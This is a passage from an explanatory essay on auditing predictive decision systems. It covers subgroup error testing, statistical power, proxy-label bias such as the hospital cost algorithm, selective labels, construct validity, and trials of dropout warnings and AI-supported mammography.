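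On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a very large set of automatically generated groups. The original loop reduced it by only 1% and made it worse on four datasets. The results were closer for small sets of named groups, where MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the original loop by 36%. In live tests, MCGrad also beat Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores along a single curve, on 24 of 27 Meta models.

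Those live tests show that MCGrad improves predictions, but they don't show that it treats small groups well. The measure of multicalibration error that Tax and colleagues use reflects the strongest statistical evidence of an error in any group, so a 1-point error among 100,000 people can count for more than a 15-point error among 100. MCGrad's stopping rule is also based on average loss, to which a small group contributes little. A deployer should still directly check the groups it is most worried about.

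### Groups nobody named

The most important groups may not be recorded. In chest X-rays, for example, a system's performance can appear to differ between the sexes because of tubes and other devices visible in the images. An unrecognised subset, such as the images that show these devices, is called a *hidden stratification*.

If the relevant traits are recorded in a table, evaluators can use a decision tree to search for groups for which a system performs poorly. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, split people at whichever trait and cut-off produce the largest standardised difference in performance, then split each part again. They advise finding the groups with one part of the data and measuring performance with another. Otherwise, performance in a group may look poor only because the search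 picked out people the system happened to get wrong.

Images have no such table. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then clustered the images using both the model's predictions and a description of each image from CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text. They fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on 22,281 others.

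This produced 15 groups, with accuracy ranging from 0.61 to 0.92. (The abstract gives the upper figure as 0.90, but the detailed results include a group at 0.92.) Accuracy for groups based on recorded facts, such as sex, age and race, ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. After a correction for testing many groups, accuracy in 11 of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly from accuracy in the remaining images.

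To validate the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to images, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag. Both marks appeared more often with the disease in the training data. The clustering separated all four combinations of the marks without any information about them. This is evidence that the method can find hidden groups, but the marks were designed to have a strong effect, and real causes of error may be harder to detect.

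Differences in base rates could explain most of the gap in accuracy. The share of patients with enlarged hearts ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups. Overall, the model flagged 47% of the images with the condition and 6% of those without it. If it had flagged images at these two rates in every group, accuracy would still have ranged from 65% to 90%, a gap of 25 points compared with the 31 observed.

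Accuracy is not very informative here, even for the groups at either end of the range. In the worst group, the model flagged 98% of the images with an enlarged heart and 98% of those without one, so its accuracy was the base rate, 61%. In the best group, about 8% of the images showed the condition, so flagging none of them would also have been about 92% accurate.

Bissoto and colleagues reply that base rates can't explain everything, because true positive rates ranged from 10% to 98% and the worst group's AUC was only 0.67, compared with 0.86 overall. That is correct, but they used the model's predictions to cluster the images. If a group consists of images with high scores, the model will flag nearly all of them whether or not the patients are ill, and the narrow spread of scores can lower the group's AUC. High scores were the only characteristic the researchers could link to the worst group.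 If those scores averaged about 61%, the group may just contain the cases about which the model was rightly uncertain. Checking calibration within the group would help settle this.

Groups with a recognisable characteristic are more useful. For example, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts in a group associated with men with a high body mass index, so a hospital could send such patients to a specialist. Another weak group contained many patients with pacemakers. The model was retrained to do better on that group. For patients with pacemakers, this raised the average of its accuracy on the sick and its accuracy on the healthy from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 images had labels for pacemakers, though, so the gain may be due to chance. The 10% figure is also imprecise. Its margin of error is 10 percentage points, which suggests that it is based on only about 35 cases.

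### How many cases are enough?

The precision of a true positive rate depends on how many members of the group have the outcome, not on how many members there are. Suppose a group includes 40 true cases and the system flags 28 of them, a rate of 0.70. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) = 0.14

The interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, so the system could be missing between about 16% and 44% of cases. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 0.55 to 0.82. If the base rate is 10%, the evaluator needs about 400 people to get even 40 cases.

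Before testing for a gap between groups, an evaluator should calculate the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true gap that the test would probably find. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use this formula:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the expected rate and n is the number of true cases in the smaller group. The factor 2.80 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a rate of 0.70:

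| True cases in each group | People in each group at a 10% base rate | 95% margin of error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 330 | 3,300 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,320 | 13,200 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The formula assumes that both groups have n cases. If a group with 40 cases is compared with a very large one, the minimum gap falls from 0.29 to about 0.20. That is still large, since in child protection it could mean that the system catches 90% of endangered children in one group and only 70% in the other.

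### Testing many groups

Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The worst result will also look worse than it is. If 20 groups each have 40 positive cases and a true positive rate of exactly 0.70, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 0.56.

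Bissoto and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the minimum detectable difference between two groups of 40 cases from 0.29 to about 0.40. Roy and colleagues used the less strict *Benjamini-Hochberg* method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. This method suits a first search, where missing a real failure may be worse than checking a false one, provided that someone then tests the reported gaps on new data.

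It also helps to name a few groups in advance, based on the law, past complaints or a plausible reason the system might fail them. Evaluators can then test those groups with more statistical power, and use a wider search to find problems they didn't expect.

### "No significant gap" is not "no gap"

A test can miss a gap because it has too few cases. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated patients for 16 diseases, measuring each gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The average gap between age groups was 0.11, but the gap wasn't statistically significant for any disease. With about 30 cases in the smallest age group, the minimum detectable difference was 0.33, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

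Larger gaps were sometimes less significant than smaller ones. A gap of 0.27 between racial groups was significant for 11 of 16 diseases, while a gap of 0.19 between people with and without secure access to food was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine cases, while the smallest food-security group had 123. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three cases, and the minimum detectable difference was above 1, larger than any possible gap. The calculated minimum is only a rough guide, though, since the gap for disability was well below it and still significant for all 16 diseases.

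To show that there is no important gap, an evaluator should set a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls within it. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.75 in a very large group and 0.70 in the group with 40 cases. The gap is 5 points, but its interval runs from 9 points in the small group's favour to 19 points against it. With a tolerance of 10 points, this result is neither a pass nor a fail. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a third verdict, "inconclusive", in its tests for clinical systems. Regulators should insist on that option, because otherwise a developer could pass a fairness test by using a small sample.

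### Borrowing strength from other groups

*Pooling* makes estimates for small groups more stable by drawing on data from other groups. Suppose true positive rates average 0.80 across all groups, and the true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the group with 28 of 40 cases flagged, the standard error is 0.072, and a standard pooled estimate gives its own rate this weight:

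0.05² / (0.05² + 0.072²) = 0.32

The pooled estimate is 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.77. This will usually be closer to the truth than 0.70, but if the system really is failing a group, pooling also pulls that group's estimate towards the average and makes the failure look smaller. Some forms of pooling can hide a failure completely. In the four-cell case, a model that estimated each combination from the average effect of sex plus the average effect of ethnicity would estimate a 50% approval rate for all four. Evaluators should publish the raw counts next to any pooled estimates.

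In a related approach, Zhang and colleagues average performance estimates over many decision trees. The averages are more stable than estimates from one tree, but they don't provide a single tree's short list of named groups.

### When group data are missing

Many developers don't report the information these tests need. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of the devices and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%.

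Leaving out people with missing data can distort a group's error rates. Suppose the 40 true cases include only people who stated their ethnicity, and another 20 true cases in the group left the question blank. Depending on how many of those 20 the system correctly identified, the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 28/60 (47%) to 48/60 (80%), even before allowing for chance. An evaluator should report this range and the error rates for people whose group is unknown.

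Guessing people's ethnicity from their names or addresses can also distort the measured gap between groups. If two groups have true positive rates of 80% and 60%, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, the observed rates will be 76% and 64%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, even if the wrong guesses are unrelated to the system's decisions. If they are related, the gap could change in either direction.

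### Should agencies collect sensitive data for testing?

The main argument for collecting sensitive data is that an agency can't find unfair treatment of a group if it doesn't know who belongs to it. Leaving the traits out of the model doesn't prevent unfair treatment, as the Universal Credit advances model showed. Roy and colleagues withheld all 15 traits they studied from their models, but the average gap between insurance groups was still 0.51. An agency that collects no sensitive data also makes it hard for anyone else to prove discrimination.

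The main argument against collecting these data is that they can harm the people they are meant to protect. A migrant may reasonably worry that a benefit office will pass on her nationality, or that a later government will use the records differently. Data can leak, and a table that combines enough traits may identify individuals. People with the most to fear may also be the least likely to answer, which would bias the sample. The law may also be an obstacle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention that singling out groups by sensitive traits for special treatment can be illegal in some contexts, although measuring a gap doesn't require treating anyone differently.

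Much of the disagreement is about who would hold the data. In Kearns and colleagues' version of the audit, the auditor needs only people's traits, the decisions and the outcomes. An independent body could therefore ask a sample of people for their traits and match the answers to decisions, without sharing those answers with caseworkers or the developer. Holding this sensitive data would still carry some risk, but the body could delete it after the test. For systems that can take away someone's income or child, testing this way seems better than not testing at all.

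Finding subgroups without sensitive data only partly makes up for not having that data. It may show that a system fails people with certain kinds of records, but not whether most of those people belong to one ethnic group.

Agencies should also calculate the minimum detectable difference before they ask anyone for sensitive information. If a group will provide only 40 true cases, the agency would be asking people to accept a privacy risk for a test that will probably miss a 15-point gap. It should wait for more cases, combine several years of data, or tell people that the test can detect only very large gaps.

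## Whether the system predicts the right thing

All of these tests compare a system's decisions with recorded outcomes. If the records measure something other than what the agency cares about, collecting more of them reduces random error but doesn't correct the mismatch.

Social scientists call the thing someone wants to measure a *construct*. It is often impossible to observe directly, so developers train and test models on a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list both for eight systems, including these:

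| System | Outcome that matters | Proxy label |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or missing a court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Maltreatment of a child | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Impact Pro, a tool for choosing patients | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |

Sometimes the label a system predicts differs by definition from the outcome it stands for. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), DWP's proxy for benefit fraud was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted too. The difference is harder to see when the label is more reliable for some groups than for others.

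### Passing every test with the wrong label

Suppose an insurer offers extra care to seriously ill people. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 200 people in A and 400 in B are seriously ill. The insurer has no direct measure of illness, so it trains a model using high medical bills as the label. All the seriously ill people in A get treatment and run up high bills, but only half of those in B do, so each group has 200 people with high bills. In each group, the model flags 150 of those 200 people and 10% of everyone else, whether or not they are ill.

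| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured against bills** | | |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 35% | 35% |
| **Measured against illness** | | |
| True positive rate | 75% | 42.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 35% | 26% |

Measured against bills, the system also has equal flagging rates, false positive shares and AUCs in both groups, and it is equally well calibrated. Yet it misses 230 of the 400 seriously ill people in B and 50 of the 200 in A. A model that predicted bills more accurately would widen this gap. If it predicted them perfectly, it would find every seriously ill person in A but only half of those in B.

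Even random mistakes in labels can distort a comparison between groups, according to research summarised in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). Suppose clerks record the wrong outcome for 5% of people in each of two groups, and the true base rate is 10% in the first group and 1% in the second. A perfect system would appear to catch 68% of cases in the first group but only 16% in the second, because most of the recorded cases in the second group are clerks' mistakes.

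### Medical costs as a proxy for illness

The insurer example simplifies a finding from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). The paper examines a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

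The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs the next year. It did not use race.

The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy for health, and people who rarely see a doctor may go undiagnosed, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

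This happened because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study suggests possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and white patients at that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

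Commentators often misread this result. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase. But the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which a model could not know in advance. It also never replaced a healthier patient with a sicker white one. A separate experiment better shows what a new label would do. The researchers trained three models on the same data and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest:

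| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though the change was larger in the simulation. The three models performed similarly by the usual measures, so a developer comparing them on accuracy alone would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label mattered so much.

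### What changed afterwards

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this label on the manufacturer's data, not in hospitals using a revised product. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still listed healthcare costs as Impact Pro's label.

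New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum developed Impact Pro, to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying it had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company added that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's own knowledge.

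The first point doesn't answer the criticism, because predicting cost accurately was what caused the bias. The study also tested the second point, and its results show that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random at each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level.

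### Rearrest and removal from home

Police don't know about every crime, so tools such as COMPAS and PATTERN predict rearrest rather than reoffending. This is a problem if police are more likely to catch some offenders than others. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods sell drugs, and police arrest 30% of the sellers in one and 15% in the other. The arrest rates are 6% and 3%, so a well-calibrated model would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend just as often. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites extensive evidence of racial disparities in arrests, even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. The problem is probably worse for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking, than for crimes that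 victims report.

PATTERN's general scale overstated Black men's risk of rearrest relative to white men's. If police also arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the scale overstated their relative risk of offending even more. The fairness theorems take the recorded base rates as given, so if policing explains part of the racial difference in the COMPAS data, part of the supposedly unavoidable conflict between fairness criteria comes from the label.

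Removal from home has a different weakness as a proxy for harm to a child. Officials decide which children to remove, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting how officials will treat a family. Some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and officials may remove others who would have been safe at home. A repeat call to the hotline is an alternative label, but Coston and colleagues note that poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again, whatever the true risk.

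Defenders of the Allegheny tool have better evidence than its label alone. Coston and colleagues describe research by Vaithianathan and others, who found that the tool's removal scores also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. Hospitals record injuries independently of the agency's decisions, so this is good evidence that the scores are related to danger. But medical costs were also closely related to illness, so ruling out the same kind of bias would require comparing injury rates among children of different races with the same score.

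Labels can also reflect the help that people received. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals were sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. In child protection, services that follow an investigation may make a home safer. A model trained on those outcomes could score similar families as low risk, and the agency would then stop investigating the families it was helping.

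### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose judges detain 400 of 1,000 defendants before trial and release the other 600, and police rearrest 120 of those released. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 20%, but nobody knows how many of the 400 detainees would have been rearrested if released. With everyone released, the rate could be anywhere from 12% (120 of 1,000, if no detainees were rearrested) to 52% (520 of 1,000, if all of them were).

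These are *selective labels*, outcomes recorded only for people whom an earlier decision allowed to be observed. They also make error rates uncertain. Suppose a new tool would flag 300 of the 400 detainees and 100 of the released defendants, and that those 100 include 40 of the 120 released defendants whom police rearrested. Its true positive rate is 33% among released defendants. The rate among all 1,000 defendants could be as low as 18%, if the only detainees who would have been rearrested are the 100 it doesn't flag, or as high as 81%, if they are the 300 it does.

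Lenders face the same problem, because they see repayments only from applicants they approve. Coston and colleagues cite a lending study in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. The problem can sustain itself if the model selects the applicants. A lender whose model underestimates how likely a group is to repay rejects its members and never sees the repayments that would correct the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this cycle.

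### Narrowing the range

The simplest remedy is to assume that detainees would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Suppose 500 of the defendants have short criminal records. Judges released 400 of them, and police rearrested 40, or 10%. The other 500 have long records. Judges released 200 of them, and police rearrested 80, or 40%. Applying these rates to the 100 detainees with short records and the 300 with long ones adds 10 + 120 = 130 rearrests to the 120 observed, so the overall rate would be 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.

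This estimate puts nobody at risk, but it is right only if the records include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that judges may see information that the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Judges must also have released some defendants of every kind, or there is nobody to compare the detainees with.

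An evaluator can make a weaker assumption and accept a range of answers. If detainees would have been between one and two times as likely to be rearrested as released defendants with similar records, they would have added between 130 and 260 rearrests, and the overall rate would have been between 25% and 38%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such ranges. The data can't show whether two times is the right limit, so someone has to justify that limit on other grounds.

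Differences between judges can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose a court assigns the 1,000 cases at random to two judges, 500 each. The lenient judge releases 400 defendants, of whom police rearrest 95. If this judge had released all 500, police would have rearrested between 95 and 195 of them, or 19% to 39%. The strict judge releases 200, of whom police rearrest 25, which gives a range of 5% to 65%. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have about the same rate, so the lenient judge's narrower range applies to both. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends this reasoning to training models.

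This method uses decisions that judges have already made, so it exposes nobody to new risks. But it fails if the court sends harder cases to particular judges, or if judges affect rearrest in other ways, such as by imposing different conditions on release. The range also stays wide unless at least one judge releases nearly everyone.

The most direct method is to release some detainees at random. If the court released 40 of the 400 and police rearrested 16 of them, the estimated rate among detainees would be 40%, and the overall rate would be 28%. With a sample of 40, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 22% to 34%. This method requires no assumption about what judges saw, but the public bears the risk of releasing people whom a judge wanted to detain. It would also keep 24 people out of jail who were not dangerous, at least as measured by rearrest.

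In a benefit system, the equivalent is to check a random sample of unflagged claims, which burdens honest claimants. Learning how much fraud the system misses seems to justify a brief check of documents. Random visits to families nobody has reported would be much harder to justify.

### Testing whether a label is valid

Coston and colleagues argue that evaluators should establish validity before they discuss fairness, because a fairness test against the wrong label answers the wrong question. They borrow the idea of *construct validity* from the social sciences, meaning the degree to which a measure captures what its designer intended. It has several aspects, which the hospital case helps to tell apart:

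| Aspect | Question | Medical cost as a measure of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the label look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people tend to need more care |
| Content validity | Do experts think it covers the outcome? | Only partly, since untreated illness costs little |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Yes overall, but not equally for Black and white patients |
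| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events later on? | Yes, since high scores went with more illness the next year |
| Discriminant validity | Does it separate the outcome from related things? | No, since it mixes illness with access to care |

A label can therefore pass several of these checks and still be badly biased. Coston and colleagues also ask whether there is a plausible causal reason for each input to predict the outcome (*internal validity*) and whether results from the training data hold where the agency will use the system (*external validity*).

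The paper suggests that developers begin by imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. A child protection agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The agency would then list the outcomes it records and identify the families for whom each one is likely to give a different answer from the oracle's. The paper presents this only as an outline for practitioners to develop, but the exercise takes little effort, and a hospital that tried it might well have noticed that the cost of a patient's care differs from the patient's need for it.

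Coston's 2026 paper turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. An evaluator chooses one or more acceptable labels, such as grades or later employment for university admissions, and an unacceptable one, such as race. The evaluator then calibrates the scores separately for each label and tests whether they predict every acceptable label better than the unacceptable one. In an admissions example, the test showed that the model predicted success better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. Coston treats a result like the one for race as inconclusive rather than as proof that the model is invalid.

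The hospital tool would probably have passed a test based only on its scores. The average score was at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients, so it is almost impossible to infer a patient's race from the score. The tool was biased because Black patients' scores should have been even higher, and finding this required a second measure of health.

When several labels are available, evaluators can compare them before training a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for this on the hospital problem with a sample of only 1,024 patients. Developers can also reconsider the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this choice using the same hospital problem. In the drug example, adding neighbourhood as an input would make the model better at predicting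 arrest but worse at identifying who sells drugs.

### The case against predicting at all

Wang and colleagues doubt that better labels are enough. They criticise what they call *predictive optimization*, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition leaves out software that applies written rules, and models that imitate past human judgements, as Amsterdam's partly did. Their argument runs as follows:

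1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. Whatever else legitimacy requires, a system must at least live up to the claims made for it.
3. Seven flaws undermine those claims, and they arise from the ordinary steps of building and using a predictive model.
4. There is evidence of all seven flaws in each of eight important systems.
5. Technical fixes can't remove the flaws without giving up what makes the approach attractive.
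6. The public should therefore presume that such systems are illegitimate until the organisations behind them show otherwise.

The seven flaws, with examples from the paper, are:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The label differs from the outcome that matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
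| The training data differ from the place of use | Some courts used a tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Defendants can't correct the information COMPAS uses about them |
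| People adapt to the measure | Borrowers open store cards to improve their credit scores |

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. The paper marks each of the 56 combinations of system and flaw as having either concrete or partial evidence, and most have only partial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues reply that the gaps often reflect companies' secrecy. Such secrecy is a good reason to demand more information, but it doesn't establish that the flaws exist.

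The fifth premise is also too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias is fixable, and their new label removed most of it in testing without a new kind of model. The impossibility theorems aren't specific to machine learning and apply equally to a caseworker's estimates. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues state their thesis more cautiously, writing that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms" rather than that they make it "presumptively illegitimate".

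The main reply is that the human process may be worse. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing each system with what the organisation would do without it, which Johnson and Zhang call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For American housing vouchers, that alternative is a list of priority categories that mixes health needs, local ties and old ideas about who deserves help, with no stated goal to test it against.

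Wang and colleagues answer that a flawed human process is not the only alternative. Agencies could use simple scoring formulas, which often perform as well as machine learning, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They could also change the institution, for instance by helping defendants get to court instead of detaining those likely to miss a hearing. But Wang and colleagues admit that lotteries may not suit bail, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

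That concession means comparing the system with the old process, which is difficult because both have the same problems with labels. Judges' decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees, and rearrest counts are as poor a measure of a judge's performance as of a model's. Still, Wang and colleagues are right that the agency should have to produce the evidence, because it holds the records and chooses whether to change the process, while a defendant or claimant usually sees only one decision. But the agency should have to justify keeping the old process by the same standard. Otherwise, a biased human system could stay in place just because nobody has measured it.

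## From a prediction to a better outcome

Even a system that accurately predicts the right outcome may help nobody. Staff may ignore the scores, or act on every score but offer help that makes no difference. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the scores are accurate, whether staff make better decisions with them, and whether people end up better off. AUC and calibration measure only the first of these.

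### High risk and high benefit

Suppose a school has tutors for 100 of its 300 students, and a model predicts each student's chance of graduating exactly right.

| Group of 100 students | Graduate without a tutor | Graduate with a tutor | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working long hours to support a family | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Failing one subject | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Doing well | 95 | 96 | 1 |

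If the school tutors the students at highest risk, two more students will graduate. Tutoring the middle group would produce 15 extra graduates, and assigning tutors by lottery would produce an average of six. The scores are perfect, but using them this way is worse than choosing at random, because a tutor can't solve the highest-risk group's problem. The school might still want to put the worst-off students first, but it would have to value an extra graduate from that group more than seven times as highly as one from the middle group.

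A *treatment effect* is the difference that help makes to a person. It is harder to predict than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a link between risk and benefit in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, but the estimates were very noisy. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials.

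Choosing people by predicted benefit clearly beat choosing them by risk in only one trial, which tested small classes. Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better predictor of benefit by letting it use people's actual outcomes, and it beat choosing by risk by a wide margin in every trial. The simulation probably exaggerates the gain, because they used the same outcomes both to choose people and to measure how much those people benefited.

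### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, race and family income, to predict whether the student will finish high school on time. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools see a colour next to each student's name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. Counsellors mainly use the colours to decide which new high school students to look at first.

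Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students with what happened to them. The AUC was 0.80. About 97% of students labeled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled yellow and fewer than 70% of those labeled red. The scores understated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school starting with the lowest scores would therefore reach White students before non-White students at equal risk.

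To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a threshold. A student whose predicted chance of graduating was 75.4% was typically marked red, while one at 75.6% was marked yellow. These students are almost identical apart from the colour, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold is evidence that the red label made a difference.

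Among 1,888 students close to the line, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −2 to 11.6. The estimate for yellow instead of green was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the study did not establish any effect on graduation. It did not rule out a large one either, since both intervals also include an increase of 5 points, which is roughly the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation.

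The design also can't show how the system affected students far from the line, or how Wisconsin would have done without it. A randomised trial could give a clearer answer. If about 80% of students near the line graduate, a trial with 1,000 students in each group would probably detect a 5-percentage-point effect on the graduation rate. Wisconsin marks about 7,000 students red in each year group, so it has enough students for a trial.

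Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same research also found fewer failed courses. A year was too short to measure the effect on graduation.

AUC's defenders are probably right that any failure in Wisconsin was due to the intervention rather than the metric. According to Liu and colleagues, the department gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did with them. It did recommend that counsellors start with students marked red, but the help those students received varied between schools.

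Still, the department promoted the system as a way to prevent students from dropping out, and an AUC of 0.80 is no evidence that it does. Without records of who received help, the department also can't tell whether the help didn't work or nobody provided it.

### A trial of software and radiologists together

The strongest evidence for a system of this kind comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

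*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The false positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

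The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher), so ecancer's statement that the software "reduces" these diagnoses by 12% is too strong. The trial was designed to establish that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did so by a narrow margin.

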